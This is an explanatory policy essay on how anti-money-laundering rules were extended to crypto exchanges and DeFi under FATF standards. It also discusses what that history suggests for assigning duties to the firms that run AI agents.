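# What the regulation of virtual asset providers teaches about governing AI agents

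## What are virtual asset service providers and AI agents?

A virtual asset service provider (VASP) is a person or firm that, as a business, exchanges, transfers or safeguards crypto tokens for others, or provides financial services related to their issue or sale. The most familiar kind is the crypto exchange, where customers buy and sell tokens such as Bitcoin for ordinary money. Since 2018 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, has asked governments to place anti-money-laundering duties on VASPs like those banks have long had. An AI agent is an AI system that plans a task and carries it out through software tools or websites, with limited human input. Governments now face a similar question about what duties to place on the firms that run AI agents.

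### Money laundering and the firms in the middle

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) defines money laundering as processing the proceeds of crime to hide where they came from. A drug gang might give its cash to "money mules", people who deposit it in their own bank accounts in small amounts and then send it to a shell company as payment for services that nobody performed. The gang can then spend the money as if it were business income.

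The FATF sets the global standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, and it reviews how countries apply them. It adopted the current Recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). They are standards for governments, which have to write them into national law. Recommendation 15 covers virtual assets and VASPs.

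The mule's bank has four main duties. Suppose the mule is a student. Customer due diligence requires the bank to identify customers, verify who they are and understand what they use the service for, so it has already checked her passport and has a rough idea of her income. Nine cash deposits in a fortnight do not fit what the bank knows about her, so it must send a suspicious transaction report to the national financial intelligence unit, which collects and analyses such reports. The bank must also keep records, so that an investigator can still follow the money from the student's account to the shell company two years later. Separately, sanctions screening requires the bank to compare the names of customers and payees with official lists of people and organisations it may not deal with.

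Banks have these duties, even though laundering is already a crime, because the state cannot watch every payment. *Licensed detection agents*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, explains that the state has in effect outsourced the watching to private firms. A bank is also much easier to find than a launderer, and it has a licence it wants to keep and money to pay a fine. *Collaborative Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Gadinis's summary of an article with Colby Mangels, gives the example of J.P. Morgan, which paid a $2.6 billion penalty for anti-money-laundering failures over Bernard Madoff's fraud and hired 8,000 compliance staff in 2014 alone.

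Gadinis also explains why the law requires firms to report suspicions. Most financial laws punish an intermediary that knew about a client's fraud or was negligent in missing it, which gives firms good reason not to find out. A duty to report mere suspicion weakens that incentive, because suspicion arises early, before the firm has invested much in the client. The authorities can also combine reports from several firms that each saw only part of a scheme.

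How well this works is disputed. By the mid-2010s US firms were filing over 1.5 million suspicious activity reports a year. Gadinis counts this as a success, since agencies used the reports to pursue tax evasion, mortgage fraud and insider trading as well as laundering. But the number could also be explained by firms reporting everything to protect themselves. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) lists known weaknesses in relying on intermediaries. They may care more about escaping liability than about stopping wrongdoing, they depend on income from the clients they are supposed to watch, and problems get missed when several of them handle one transaction.

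According to the harshest estimate, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, banks and similar firms spend more than $200 billion a year on these controls and detect less than 1% of the laundering. The percentage is uncertain because nobody knows how much laundering there is. The usual estimate, 2% to 5% of world GDP, goes back to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1998. In UNODC's *Tracing dirty money* (2011), a senior official called that range still plausible but said that precise estimates were impossible. The 1% also leaves out criminals whom the checks deter. Still, even if the true share were ten times higher, nine tenths of the money would go undetected.

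### Tokens, wallets and exchanges

The FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) defines a virtual asset as a digital representation of value that people can trade or transfer and can use to pay or invest. The definition excludes digital versions of ordinary currency, as well as securities and other financial assets that the FATF's other standards already cover. Virtual assets are generally recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger with identical copies kept on many computers, so no bank has to keep the accounts.

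A stablecoin is a virtual asset built to hold a steady price, usually one US dollar. The issuer typically takes in dollars, keeps reserves and promises to buy the tokens back at the same rate. Stablecoins were worth $316 billion in October 2025, only about 8% of all virtual assets, yet their daily trading volume was almost three times Bitcoin's. Many issuers can freeze the tokens at a particular address, which nobody can do with Bitcoin.

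A wallet stores the keys that let owners use their tokens, not the tokens themselves. In the SEC's *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, staff of the US securities regulator compare the public key to an email address, which anyone can use to send you something, and the private key to a password. Anyone who has the private key can move the tokens, and an owner who loses it loses the tokens permanently. A company keeps the private key for the customer in a hosted wallet, while the user of an unhosted wallet keeps it themselves, with no company in between.

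A custodian is a business that looks after other people's private keys, and an exchange usually does this too. According to *Crypto Assets*, an investor guide from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, trading platforms record who owns what, arrange custody and let customers trade.

Suppose Marta, in Lisbon, wants to send her brother Rui 100 dollars' worth of a stablecoin:

1. She opens an account at an exchange, which checks her identity document and asks what she wants the account for.
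2. She pays by bank transfer, and the exchange credits her with 100 tokens. Nothing need happen on the blockchain at this point, since the exchange can simply update its own books. It holds the keys.
3. She types in Rui's address. The exchange signs the transfer with its private key, and the public ledger now shows 100 tokens moving from one string of characters to another.

If Rui has an account at another exchange, the travel rule applies, and Marta's exchange must send identifying information about the payer and payee along with the transfer. If the other exchange's country has not yet brought the rule into force, Marta's exchange may have nobody to swap the data with, which the industry calls the sunrise problem. If Rui has an unhosted wallet, there is no firm at his end. He can send the tokens to a friend's unhosted wallet, and the friend can send them on again, without any business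 having to ask who they are. The FATF's standards generally place duties on intermediaries rather than on individuals, with exceptions such as sanctions.

The ledger permanently records each of these hops but not the names of the people behind them. Patti's *Towards a Global Anti-Money Laundering Law for Crypto-Assets* emphasizes that crypto is far easier to trace than its reputation suggests, but that someone has to connect an address to a person, and the VASP is best placed to do it. VASPs are also the main place where people turn tokens into ordinary money. That makes an exchange a control point, a business that users must pass through and that the law can bind. The FATF's report on stablecoins describes a case from France in which money from online casinos arrived as crypto at a French VASP, was converted to stablecoins almost at once and then went out as ordinary currency to several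 bank accounts. The gambling did not match what the VASP knew about its customers, so it filed a report with Tracfin, the French financial intelligence unit.

Patti concludes that regulators should concentrate on VASPs and not extend the same duties to DeFi arrangements, meaning financial services run through blockchain software and the people and governance around them. The FATF, by contrast, treats anyone with "control or sufficient influence" over such a service as a possible VASP, and it regards many of these services as decentralised in name only.

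FATF's latest progress review, FATF (2026), found that countries still struggle to identify who is carrying on VASP activities, even when the providers are ordinary businesses. Much of the difficulty comes from offshore providers, which serve customers in countries where they are neither incorporated nor located.

### AI agents and the parties behind them

Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an AI agent takes action for its user. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note published by the IMF, describes systems that interpret a user's objective, break it into tasks and use digital services largely on their own.

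An AI agent can involve up to four parties. The model developer trains the AI model. The agent provider runs or offers the agent that deals with third parties for users, which in practice means connecting a model to tools, accounts and instructions. The deploying business uses the agent in its own product or office. The user tells the agent what to do. One company can fill several of these roles, and some developers sell agents built on their own models directly to the public.

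The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, which is not always the person typing. A customer who asks an airline's AI agent for a refund is its user, but the agent acts for the airline.

For example, Daniel uses a travel company's app. The app contains an assistant that the company rents from an agent provider, which pays a developer for access to a model. Daniel asks for a hotel near the station in Lyon for two nights, at under 150 euros a night. The assistant searches several sites, compares rooms, fills in a booking form and pays with the card Daniel has stored in the app.

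Davidovic and Tourpe divide a payment like this into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent turns Daniel's wish into a particular thing to buy. In the authorisation layer, the payment system establishes that he approved it. In the settlement layer, the money moves and the transfer becomes final. The problems they identify are mostly in authorisation. Payment systems authorise by fixed rules, which give the same answer every time, but an AI model works with probabilities and may interpret "near the station" differently from one day to the next. If it books a non-refundable room four kilometres out, the card details are genuine and the price is under the limit, even though Daniel never wanted the room. Davidovic and Tourpe treat liability for such payments as an open legal question.

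They also expect agents to make payments harder to trace. The hotel in Lyon has a guest's name and a card number, but it may not know that software chose the room, which company ran the software or what Daniel asked for. "Know-your-agent" proposals, named after the banks' "know your customer" checks, would add checks on an agent's identity, its principal and the limits of its authority.

An AI agent may also have no provider to ask. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Someone who downloads such a model and connects it to freely available agent software is running an agent without a provider, much as the holder of an unhosted wallet holds virtual assets without an exchange.

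### Why compare them, and where the comparison splits

With both virtual assets and AI agents, software acts across borders for people whom the other party may be unable to identify, and there are usually intermediary firms that the law can bind. The crypto rules are further along, and have been in force long enough to show where such firms comply and where customers bypass them.

The crypto rules raise two questions about AI agents. The direct one concerns agents that move money, and is largely about how far existing rules reach. If Daniel's assistant held stablecoins for him and sent them where he asked, and its provider ran this as a business, the provider would be doing what a VASP does, whether a clerk or a model started the transfer. If the assistant only types his card number into a form, the bank behind the card already has anti-money-laundering duties, and it is much less obvious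 that the provider should have any. The FATF does not count firms as VASPs if they only supply ancillary products, such as hardware wallets, and do not carry on VASP activities themselves. Some agent providers will want to argue that they belong in that group.

The analogy concerns everything else an agent might do. The same assistant could e-mail forty hotels to haggle, post a review under Daniel's name or file a complaint with the city of Lyon. Money-laundering law does not apply to these actions. If lawmakers wanted the provider to identify its users or report suspicious behaviour, they would have to write new rules, and crypto regulation could serve only as a model.

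The answers may well differ. A bank can call a student's deposit suspicious because it knows roughly what students earn, but it is hard to name a similar baseline for judging whether an agent has sent too many e-mails. More important, a launderer usually wants ordinary money in the end and so has a reason to use an exchange, whereas someone who uses an agent to send a public office thousands of fake complaints has nothing to exchange. The analogy holds only to the extent that agents have similar control points, and it is not yet clear which businesses, if any, users of agents cannot do without.

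## How were money-laundering rules extended to crypto businesses?

Lawmakers designed anti-money-laundering duties for banks long before bitcoin existed. Regulators extended them to crypto exchanges mainly by interpreting existing rules broadly, starting with the United States in 2013. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) made this a global standard in 2018 and 2019, and most national laws followed over the next several years.

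### The first rules, 2013 to 2017

Four years after Bitcoin launched, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers the country's main anti-money-laundering law, explained how that law applied to Bitcoin. The guidance, FinCEN (2013), answered questions from banks, law enforcement and other regulators. It also seemed to close a gap that the law firm Perkins Coie pointed out: a virtual currency with no identifiable provider or seller fell outside the Treasury's rules on prepaid products, and so outside their identity checks.

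In its guidance, FinCEN sorted people by what they do with virtual currency. A user gets it to buy goods or services. An exchanger is in business to swap it for ordinary money or other virtual currency. An administrator is in business to issue it and can also take it out of circulation. Users have no duties under the guidance. Exchangers and administrators generally count as money transmitters, so they have to register, keep records and file reports, like a company that wires money abroad.

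US regulations already defined money transmission as accepting "currency, funds, or other value that substitutes for currency" and sending it to another person or place by any means. FinCEN decided that bitcoin exchangers were not foreign-exchange dealers, because no country had made bitcoin legal tender and so it was not legally currency. But bitcoin was value that substitutes for currency, so the existing definition of money transmission covered exchangers without new legislation.

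The reading had some odd results for people who mined bitcoins, which means earning new coins by running the computers that maintain the ledger. The 2013 guidance treated a miner who spent her coins on a sofa as a user, but one who sold them for dollars and bought the same sofa as a money transmitter.

The FATF moved more cautiously. Its June 2014 report, *Virtual Currencies*, offered definitions and a preliminary risk assessment to regulators who were unsure how to deal with the new payment method. A year later, in *Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach to Virtual Currencies* (2015), the FATF advised countries to regulate the points where virtual currency meets ordinary money, chiefly exchangers, and to leave alone people who only buy things with it. Like the US Treasury, the FATF relied on an existing category, since an exchanger that transfers value for customers can count as a financial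 institution. The guidance was not binding, and it postponed some of the harder cases, such as transfers between people that do not go through an exchange.

The FATF reported that some countries had already acted. In December 2013, China's central bank and four other authorities told bitcoin services to identify their customers, and in June 2014 Canada amended its law to treat dealers in virtual currency as money services businesses. A year later, Canada was still drafting the regulations that would define who was covered.

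Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, went bankrupt in February 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of bitcoins. Japan responded with a law, in force from April 2017, that requires exchanges to register, check customers' identities and keep customers' assets separate from their own. New York's financial regulator introduced its "BitLicense" in June 2015, with rules on capital and cybersecurity as well as money laundering. Both regimes went well beyond the FATF's advice, which did not protect customers if an exchange lost their money.

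### From advice to a standard, 2018 to 2021

Mondaq's *Financial Action Task Force Defines Virtual Assets and Calls for Further Regulation* noted that some countries never acted on the 2015 advice. In July 2018 the finance ministers and central bankers of the G20, the group of large economies, asked the FATF to clarify by October how its standards applied to crypto, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

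The FATF met the deadline by amending Recommendation 15, which until then had dealt with new technologies in general, at its October meeting. It also added definitions of virtual assets and VASPs to its glossary. FATF (2018) attributes the change to the G20's request and the increasing use of virtual assets for laundering and terrorist financing.

The FATF added a single sentence to the Recommendation, quoted by Patti, under which countries should regulate VASPs to prevent money laundering, license or register them, and make sure that they comply. The FATF's *Regulation of virtual assets* (2018), a statement released with the amendment, let countries treat VASPs as financial institutions, as one of the non-financial businesses that also have anti-money-laundering duties (casinos, for example), or as a separate category. Countries could also ban virtual assets. The FATF added that its standards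 did not imply any protection for investors.

One sentence leaves a lot open, so the FATF wrote an interpretive note to go with it. By February 2019 the note was finished except for paragraph 7(b), which applies the travel rule and on which the FATF wanted to hear from industry, according to its *Regulation virtual assets interpretive note* (2019). It adopted the whole note that June. Under the FATF's *Public Statement on Virtual Assets and Related Providers* (2019), VASPs have the full range of preventive duties, "just like other entities" under anti-money-laundering rules, and countries may not leave supervision to an industry body. Identity checks also became stricter. The 2015 guidance had suggested that exchangers identify one-off customers who changed more than 15,000 dollars or euros, and the threshold in the current standard, as Patti describes it, is 1,000.

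In 2021 the FATF issued longer guidance on points that countries and firms had found unclear. The FATF says the guidance covers, among other things, who counts as a VASP, how the standards apply to stablecoins and what countries can do about transfers made without a provider.

The European Union moved more slowly. In July 2014 the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, made two proposals, which the FATF summarised in its 2015 guidance. As a stopgap, the EU would put exchanges under its anti-money-laundering directive. In the long term, it would create a new body of rules, with capital requirements, separate client accounts and a "scheme governing authority" answerable for the integrity of each virtual currency, including its software. Negotiators left even the stopgap out of the directive they were then working on, and EU law included it only in 2018.

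Much of the long-term plan became the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), though MiCA did not make any authority responsible for Bitcoin itself. Transparency International EU's *European Union's legislative framework on virtual assets* (2026) explains that MiCA requires crypto firms to obtain authorisation, safeguard clients' assets and follow rules against market abuse. The EU adopted MiCA on 31 May 2023, together with a Transfer of Funds Regulation that extends the travel rule to crypto. A further package in 2024 gave crypto firms the full set of anti-money-laundering duties and created an EU authority that will directly supervise some of the riskiest cross-border firms.

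### How the FATF gets its standards into national law

The FATF has no power to make law, yet Patti counts over 200 jurisdictions that have committed to its standards. Its main tool for holding them to that is the mutual evaluation, in which officials from some countries inspect another. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, set out how it runs:

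1. At least six months before the visit, the FATF's secretariat agrees a timetable with the country, which then has to show that its laws meet the standards and that they work.
2. A team of about five experts, including legal, financial and law-enforcement specialists, visits for around ten working days.
3. At least 27 weeks pass between the visit and the final discussion, while the team and the country go through the draft report and try to settle their disagreements.
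4. The plenary, the meeting of FATF members, adopts the report and has the last word on its content.

The report rates the country's laws against each Recommendation, and separately rates how well the system works in practice. Countries then send follow-up reports, and the FATF can raise a rating once the law has improved. The FATF reports that it raised ratings for Austria, Denmark and Malaysia at the October 2018 meeting where it amended Recommendation 15.

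The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists, which it updates every February, June and October. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their problems under increased monitoring. The Bahamas, Botswana and Ghana came under monitoring at that same meeting in 2018. The "black list" is for countries that do not cooperate or have done too little. The FATF asks other governments to require extra checks, and sometimes countermeasures, for these countries. In February 2021 the black list held only Iran and North Korea.

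Grey-listing puts pressure on a country through banks, although it forbids no transactions. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks keep country-risk ratings in automated compliance systems and update them when the FATF publishes its list. Payments from a newly listed country may then get more scrutiny. A foreign bank may close the account through which a local bank makes its dollar payments, because the extra checks cost more than the account is worth. The local banks tell the finance ministry, which gives the government a strong reason to pass whatever law the FATF wants.

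The threat of being listed is weaker for crypto than it sounds, because Recommendation 15 is only one of forty and the lists reflect a country's whole system. According to the FATF, evaluators had rated 97 of 149 countries only partially compliant or non-compliant with Recommendation 15 by April 2026. A bad rating on crypto is evidently not enough to put a country on the grey list, which had 19 countries on it in February 2021.

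### What grey-listing costs a country

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates how much foreign money a country loses when it is gray-listed, using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing ones. The effect is hard to isolate because a gray-listed country may have other troubles that would have put off investors anyway, and many other things affect capital flows. There were 2,842 variables to choose from, among them exchange rates, credit ratings, US interest rates and their combinations.

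They chose the control variables with lasso, a statistical method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. One run selected variables that predict capital inflows, and another selected variables that predict grey-listing. They then put every variable selected in either run into an ordinary regression, along with a marker for the quarters around a listing. A single run predicting inflows could drop a variable closely tied to listing but only loosely to inflows, and omitting it could distort the result.

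Inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. Since the data are quarterly, a country that produces $100 billion a year would receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter. That drop is on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis, when only a quarter of emerging and developing countries saw a larger quarterly fall.

The result has weaknesses. Missing data left 81 countries in the regression, 28 of which had been on the list, and listings made up only about 0.7% of the observations. The estimate also falls from 7.6% to 4.8% when the window around each listing shrinks from three quarters on either side to one. In earlier work, Kudrle saw little systematic effect in 38 tax havens, and Collin, Cook and Soramaki found 7% to 10% fewer payments into listed countries but no consistent change in payments out.

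Lagarda and Verastegui's newer estimate is much lower, at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or about $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same imaginary country. Their sample included more listed countries, 45 of 86. They also compared inflows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Slow-moving economic problems are unlikely to cause a sudden drop on a publication date, so the lower range is probably safer. Even that is a lot of money to lose over a gap in the law, and only 40% to 70% of the loss came back after a country left the list.

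Neither paper measures whether listing reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that some of the missing money may have moved to channels outside their data, including stablecoins. If so, listing a country for weak controls could push its people towards crypto.

### Why regulators extended the old rules

To combat money laundering, regulators mostly treated crypto exchanges as a new kind of money-transfer firm or bank rather than designing a regime from scratch.

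The best argument for extending existing rules is speed. The US Treasury only had to interpret rules it already had, whereas Europe's purpose-built regime became fully applicable more than ten years after the European Banking Authority proposed one. Officials who already inspected money-transfer firms could also inspect exchanges, and the FATF could add Recommendation 15 to its existing evaluations, while a separate crypto treaty would have needed its own inspectors. The FATF also wanted countries to treat similar services alike, according to their function and risk.

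The case against extending the old rules to crypto is that they assume a firm that holds the customer's money, knows who the customer is and can stop a payment. Exchanges fit that description, but much of crypto does not. In 2015 the FATF acknowledged that the software behind most virtual currencies did not identify anyone, that law enforcement had no central office to investigate, and that the technology could not prevent person-to-person transfers. Services with no obvious operator have been even harder to regulate. The FATF found that by 2026 only two countries had licensed or registered a decentralised finance (DeFi) arrangement.

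Patti also objects to the cost of compliance. Large banks have set a standard that start-ups struggle to meet, and many banks responded to the risks of crypto by refusing to deal with crypto firms at all. That is a problem for a policy that relies on exchanges as the supervised gateway between crypto and the banking system.

A new regime, though, probably would not have handled the hard cases better. The European Banking Authority's plan needed somebody to be answerable for Bitcoin's software, and nobody is. Any system that assigns duties to firms fails where there is no firm. Borrowing from banking rules was therefore a sensible choice for exchanges, and the gaps elsewhere have more to do with decentralisation than with the borrowing.

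Regulators could take the same shortcut with AI agents only where the agents move money, because money-laundering law has no definition that could cover the rest of what agents do.

### How long it took

Bitcoin's inventor created the first block of its ledger on 3 January 2009, according to Misra (2024) in *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets*.

| Step | Date | Time since Bitcoin's launch |
|---|---|---|
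| US Treasury guidance | March 2013 | 4 years 2 months |
| FATF's non-binding guidance | June 2015 | 6 years 5 months |
| Recommendation 15 amended | October 2018 | 9 years 9 months |
| FATF's interpretive note | June 2019 | 10 years 5 months |
| MiCA fully applicable in the EU | December 2024 | 16 years |
| Licensing duty or full ban in more than half of countries | 2025 | about 16 years |

Some of the early delay was reasonable, since for its first year or two Bitcoin was a hobby with hardly any businesses to regulate. The five years between the US guidance and the global standard are harder to excuse, because the Treasury had already worked out whom to regulate. The FATF gave much the same answer in 2015, but only as non-binding advice.

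The last row of the table uses the yearly surveys reported by the FATF. Out of 205 countries, 96 either required VASPs to have a licence or registration or banned them completely in 2024, rising to 113 in 2025 and 116 in 2026. More countries answered in 2025, which may explain part of that year's increase. The surveys also rely on governments' own answers, and evaluators have been stricter. By April 2026, evaluators had found satisfactory licensing rules in only 59 of the 149 countries they had assessed.

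## Who counts as a virtual asset service provider?

The FATF's crypto rules bind only firms that meet its definition of a VASP. Exchanges and custodians clearly meet it, while miners and the makers of wallet hardware fall outside. The definition is hardest to apply to DeFi arrangements, where software does the work of an exchange, and to developers who publish tools for moving tokens but never hold anyone's money.

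### The definition

The FATF's glossary lists five activities, and a business needs to carry on only one of them to be a VASP:

1. exchanging virtual assets for ordinary money
2. exchanging one virtual asset for another
3. transferring virtual assets
4. keeping or administering virtual assets, or "instruments enabling control" over them
5. taking part in, or providing, financial services related to an issuer's offer or sale of a virtual asset

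Marta's exchange in Lisbon does the first, third and fourth, since it sells her tokens for euros, sends them to Rui and holds the keys. The second activity closes a gap in the FATF's 2015 advice, which concentrated on exchanges between crypto and ordinary money and offered little guidance on sites that only swap Bitcoin for other tokens. The "instruments" in the fourth are mainly private keys, so a custodian counts even though the tokens are recorded on a public ledger that it does not run. The fifth would cover a firm that a start-up hires to sell its new token to investors.

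The definition applies only to those "not covered elsewhere under the Recommendations", so a bank that starts storing crypto for its clients still counts as a bank and has a bank's duties.

A VASP must also act "as a business". The FATF's *Updated Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach to Virtual Assets* (2021) takes this to mean acting for commercial reasons and with some regularity. A student who sells her flatmate 50 euros' worth of Bitcoin once is not a VASP, but she probably is one if she advertises and does it every weekend for a margin. US rules are similar. According to Morgan Lewis' *FinCEN Issues Guidance on Cryptos* (2019), the US Treasury puts people who trade this way under the same duties as other money transmitters.

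The activity must be "for or on behalf of" somebody else. Rui can move as many tokens as he likes from his unhosted wallet without becoming a VASP, because he has no customer. The same is true of a company moving its own reserves. Users of unhosted wallets fall outside the definition more because of this phrase than because of any decision to treat them leniently. A VASP that sends tokens to such a wallet still has duties under the travel rule.

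The last part of the definition is the verb "conducts": a VASP conducts one of the five activities. The FATF's 2021 guidance extended the verb to cover "active facilitation" of a service. The Digital Chamber, a US crypto trade association, had lobbied on the wording and welcomed the result as narrower than the FATF's draft. The final wording is still broad enough to cover a firm that never handles a customer's tokens, which will matter for AI agents that pay on a user's behalf.

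### Websites, miners and wallet makers

Active facilitation matters most for front ends, the websites and apps through which people use blockchain software. Suppose one site lets Rui connect his wallet, finds him the best price for a swap, routes his order and charges a 0.25% fee. Another site only shows him the same prices in a table. The FATF would probably count the first operator as a VASP, although it never holds Rui's money, but not the second, because it only displays public information. In its *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance* (2026), the FATF bases the distinction on whether an operator executes transactions, routes orders or otherwise takes part in the transfer, and asks authorities to decide case by case.

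Countries define virtual asset service providers differently. Some regulate sites that "arrange" crypto services even if the operator doesn't control the underlying software. In Japan, a working group advising the financial regulator suggested in December 2025 that apps connecting residents to decentralised exchanges may need rules in proportion to their risk, including customer due diligence. It thought that writing and releasing the exchange software itself might remain outside the law.

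The FATF's standards generally do not cover miners, even though processing strangers' transfers for pay closely resembles transferring virtual assets for others as a business. The FATF treats mining as running the payment infrastructure. A miner who also provides VASP services is covered, so a mining pool that holds its members' coins in wallets may count even though a lone miner does not. The maker of a hardware wallet sells a device and leaves the customer with the keys, so it does not safeguard assets for others.

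The FATF's standards apply to people and firms, so they never cover software itself. The remaining question is whether a person or firm is behind the program.

### When software provides the service

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs automatically when someone sends it tokens or instructions. DeFi arrangements provide financial services through such programs. On a decentralised exchange, for instance, users deposit two kinds of token into a shared pool, and a formula in the contract sets the price between them. When Rui sends 100 stablecoins, the contract pays him the other token from the pool and charges him a small fee, which goes to the depositors. No one approves the trade, and Rui usually doesn't have to identify himself.

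Users had deposited about $87 billion in DeFi arrangements by May 2026, up about 85% in three years, though the FATF puts the sector at only 4% to 6% of the virtual asset market. It describes DeFi as a stack of five layers and applies its standards to each separately:

| Layer | What it contains | Who falls under the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | The blockchain itself, such as Ethereum, which records transactions and makes them final | Generally nobody, unless they also provide VASP services |
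| Asset | Tokens, including stablecoins | Anyone who provides VASP services with them |
| Protocol | The smart contracts that set prices and rules | Anyone with control or sufficient influence over the contracts |
| Application | Websites, phone apps and wallets that give people access to the contracts | Operators who provide or facilitate VASP services |
| Aggregation | Tools that combine many protocols and find the best route | Operators who provide or facilitate VASP services |

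Different people can control different layers. One company may run the website while another group controls the contracts, and both can have duties.

The FATF then sorts whole arrangements into three categories by whether they have a controller and whether authorities can identify it. In a centralised arrangement, authorities can identify the controller, and the FATF's standards apply in full. In the second category, someone has control but hides behind pseudonymous addresses. The standards also apply here, but the FATF lets authorities treat the arrangement as unregulated in practice if they have tried all reasonable means and still cannot identify the controller. A truly decentralised arrangement has no controller and lies outside the standards.

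This division is sensible, but the middle category is awkward because a controller who hides well enough gets much the same treatment as one who does not exist.

### Signs of control or sufficient influence

The FATF understands control as the ability to make key decisions in the arrangement, but a controller may also be anyone who materially influences important operations "and/or" derives significant economic benefit from them. Ordinary token holders who have no say do not count, even if their tokens rise in value.

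Some signs of control are on the blockchain, where anyone can check them:

- Someone holds a key that can upgrade the contracts or shut them down. An undisclosed key is worse than one that the developers have announced for emergencies.
- A person or group can change fees, rewards or risk limits alone.
- Someone can choose or override the oracle, the service that supplies outside data such as prices to the contracts.
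- One party dominates the contracts on which the rest depend, or decides who may use a restricted pool.
- Fees flow to particular addresses.
- A few wallets hold most of the governance tokens, which carry votes on changes to the protocol, or so few holders vote that a handful of them decide.

The FATF also looks at who signs for the treasury, who runs the public website, who sets development priorities, who controls the branding and official messages, and whether a company or foundation employs the main developers or owns the intellectual property. Supervisors can gather this information from voting records, forums and published audits, or from suspicious transaction reports and seized chat messages.

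Reed Smith's *Overview of changes to FATF guidance for VAs and VASPs* (2021) shows that by 2021 the FATF was already asking about control over the assets or the protocol, and about a continuing business relationship with users. The 2026 report mostly adds detail to this basic idea.

The FATF does not specify what share of votes amounts to control or rank the signs of control, and it leaves countries to set their own criteria. That flexibility is reasonable when arrangements differ so much, but two supervisors could reach opposite conclusions about the same protocol. The FATF acknowledges that arrangements may move to countries with looser tests.

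The list also seems to conflict with the FATF's exclusions. It includes oracle providers among the possible controllers, yet the FATF says that supplying data to smart contracts is not in itself a financial service. Both can be true if the provider also has power over the rest of the arrangement, but a small data company would still have trouble working out whether it counts as a virtual asset service provider.

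A developer who keeps an emergency key that can pause the contracts during a theft risks looking like a controller, and could lower that risk by destroying the key. But the FATF wants the police to know who holds such keys, because the keys can be used to stop stolen money from leaving. It says that openly disclosed emergency powers "may or may not" indicate control, which leaves developers unsure whether keeping a key will count against them.

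### The test applied to an invented protocol

Suppose a decentralised exchange named Larkspur advertises itself as "owned by its community". It has issued 10 million governance tokens. Larkspur Labs, the company that built it, holds 1.8 million, the company's two founders hold 700,000 between them, and a venture fund holds 1.2 million. The other 6.3 million are spread over 8,000 wallets.

The company and its founders can usually win a vote with 25% of the tokens, because small holders usually vote only about 15% of theirs, or 945,000. If all the large holders vote, the total is 4,645,000 tokens, and the founders' side has 2.5 million of them, or 54%. It then wins even if the fund and every small holder who votes oppose it. To defeat it, the fund would need the support of about 21% of the small holders' tokens.

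Changing the exchange's contracts requires three of five administrator keys. The two founders hold one each, a company engineer holds the third, the fund holds the fourth and an outside security researcher holds the fifth. The founders and the engineer can therefore change the contracts without anyone else's approval. The same keys control a treasury that receives 0.05% of every trade, about $1 million a month on $2 billion of trading. Larkspur Labs also runs the website.

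The keys alone are enough to show that Larkspur is centralised. At a minimum, the FATF wants the country where the company was created to license or register it, and other countries where it has customers may do so too. The outside researcher, who holds one key and receives no fees, looks much less like a controller.

If five pseudonymous addresses held the keys and no company were visible, Larkspur would fall into the middle category, and supervisors would have to trace the wallets. If the founders announced that token holders would decide every upgrade by vote, little would change, because the founders' side would win the votes.

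If they destroy the keys, so that nobody can alter the contracts, and abolish the treasury fee, the token holders have nothing left to vote on. The protocol is then probably truly decentralised. Larkspur Labs could still be a VASP if its website routes customers' orders.

A US regulator has dealt with a case close to the paper transfer of control. The founders of bZeroX, a company behind a crypto trading protocol, handed control of the protocol to the Ooki DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that runs a protocol through token votes. The founders advertised the change as a way to avoid US commodities law and kept governance tokens themselves. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises US derivatives markets, took the DAO to court. In June 2023, a federal judge held that the DAO was a "person" under the law and ordered it to pay over $643,000.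 This was a default judgment because nobody appeared for the DAO, and courts have yet to test the reasoning in a contested case.

### When authorities find no controller

If an arrangement has nobody to license, the FATF turns to the regulated businesses that deal with it. It advises supervisors to tell banks and VASPs about the risks and the conditions under which they may deal with such an arrangement. A bank or VASP that does so should check the arrangement's underlying users, including their identity.

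Stablecoin issuers can help more directly, because some can freeze their coins at a given address even while the coins pass through software that nobody controls. The FATF says stablecoins make up 90% of the virtual assets in DeFi. Exchanges can freeze stolen tokens when a thief tries to convert them into ordinary money, and front ends can reject addresses they associate with crime. The FATF also suggests building checks into the contracts, such as requiring proof that somebody has verified a user's identity. If a truly decentralised arrangement has effective checks like these, banks and VASPs could do fewer of their own.

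If an arrangement refuses to cooperate with the authorities and the risks are high, a country may prohibit it from operating on its territory, but the FATF calls this a last resort. It is unclear how a prohibition would affect a contract that runs on thousands of computers abroad.

All this advice depends on criminals eventually needing a regulated business. The FATF warns that criminals may need one less often as people begin to spend crypto without first changing it into ordinary money.

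### How little the test has produced

The FATF surveyed 142 jurisdictions for its 2026 review. Only 26 had assessed the risks of DeFi, and 132 had identified no arrangement on their territory that qualified for regulation. Four required such arrangements to be licensed or registered, and two had licensed or registered at least one.

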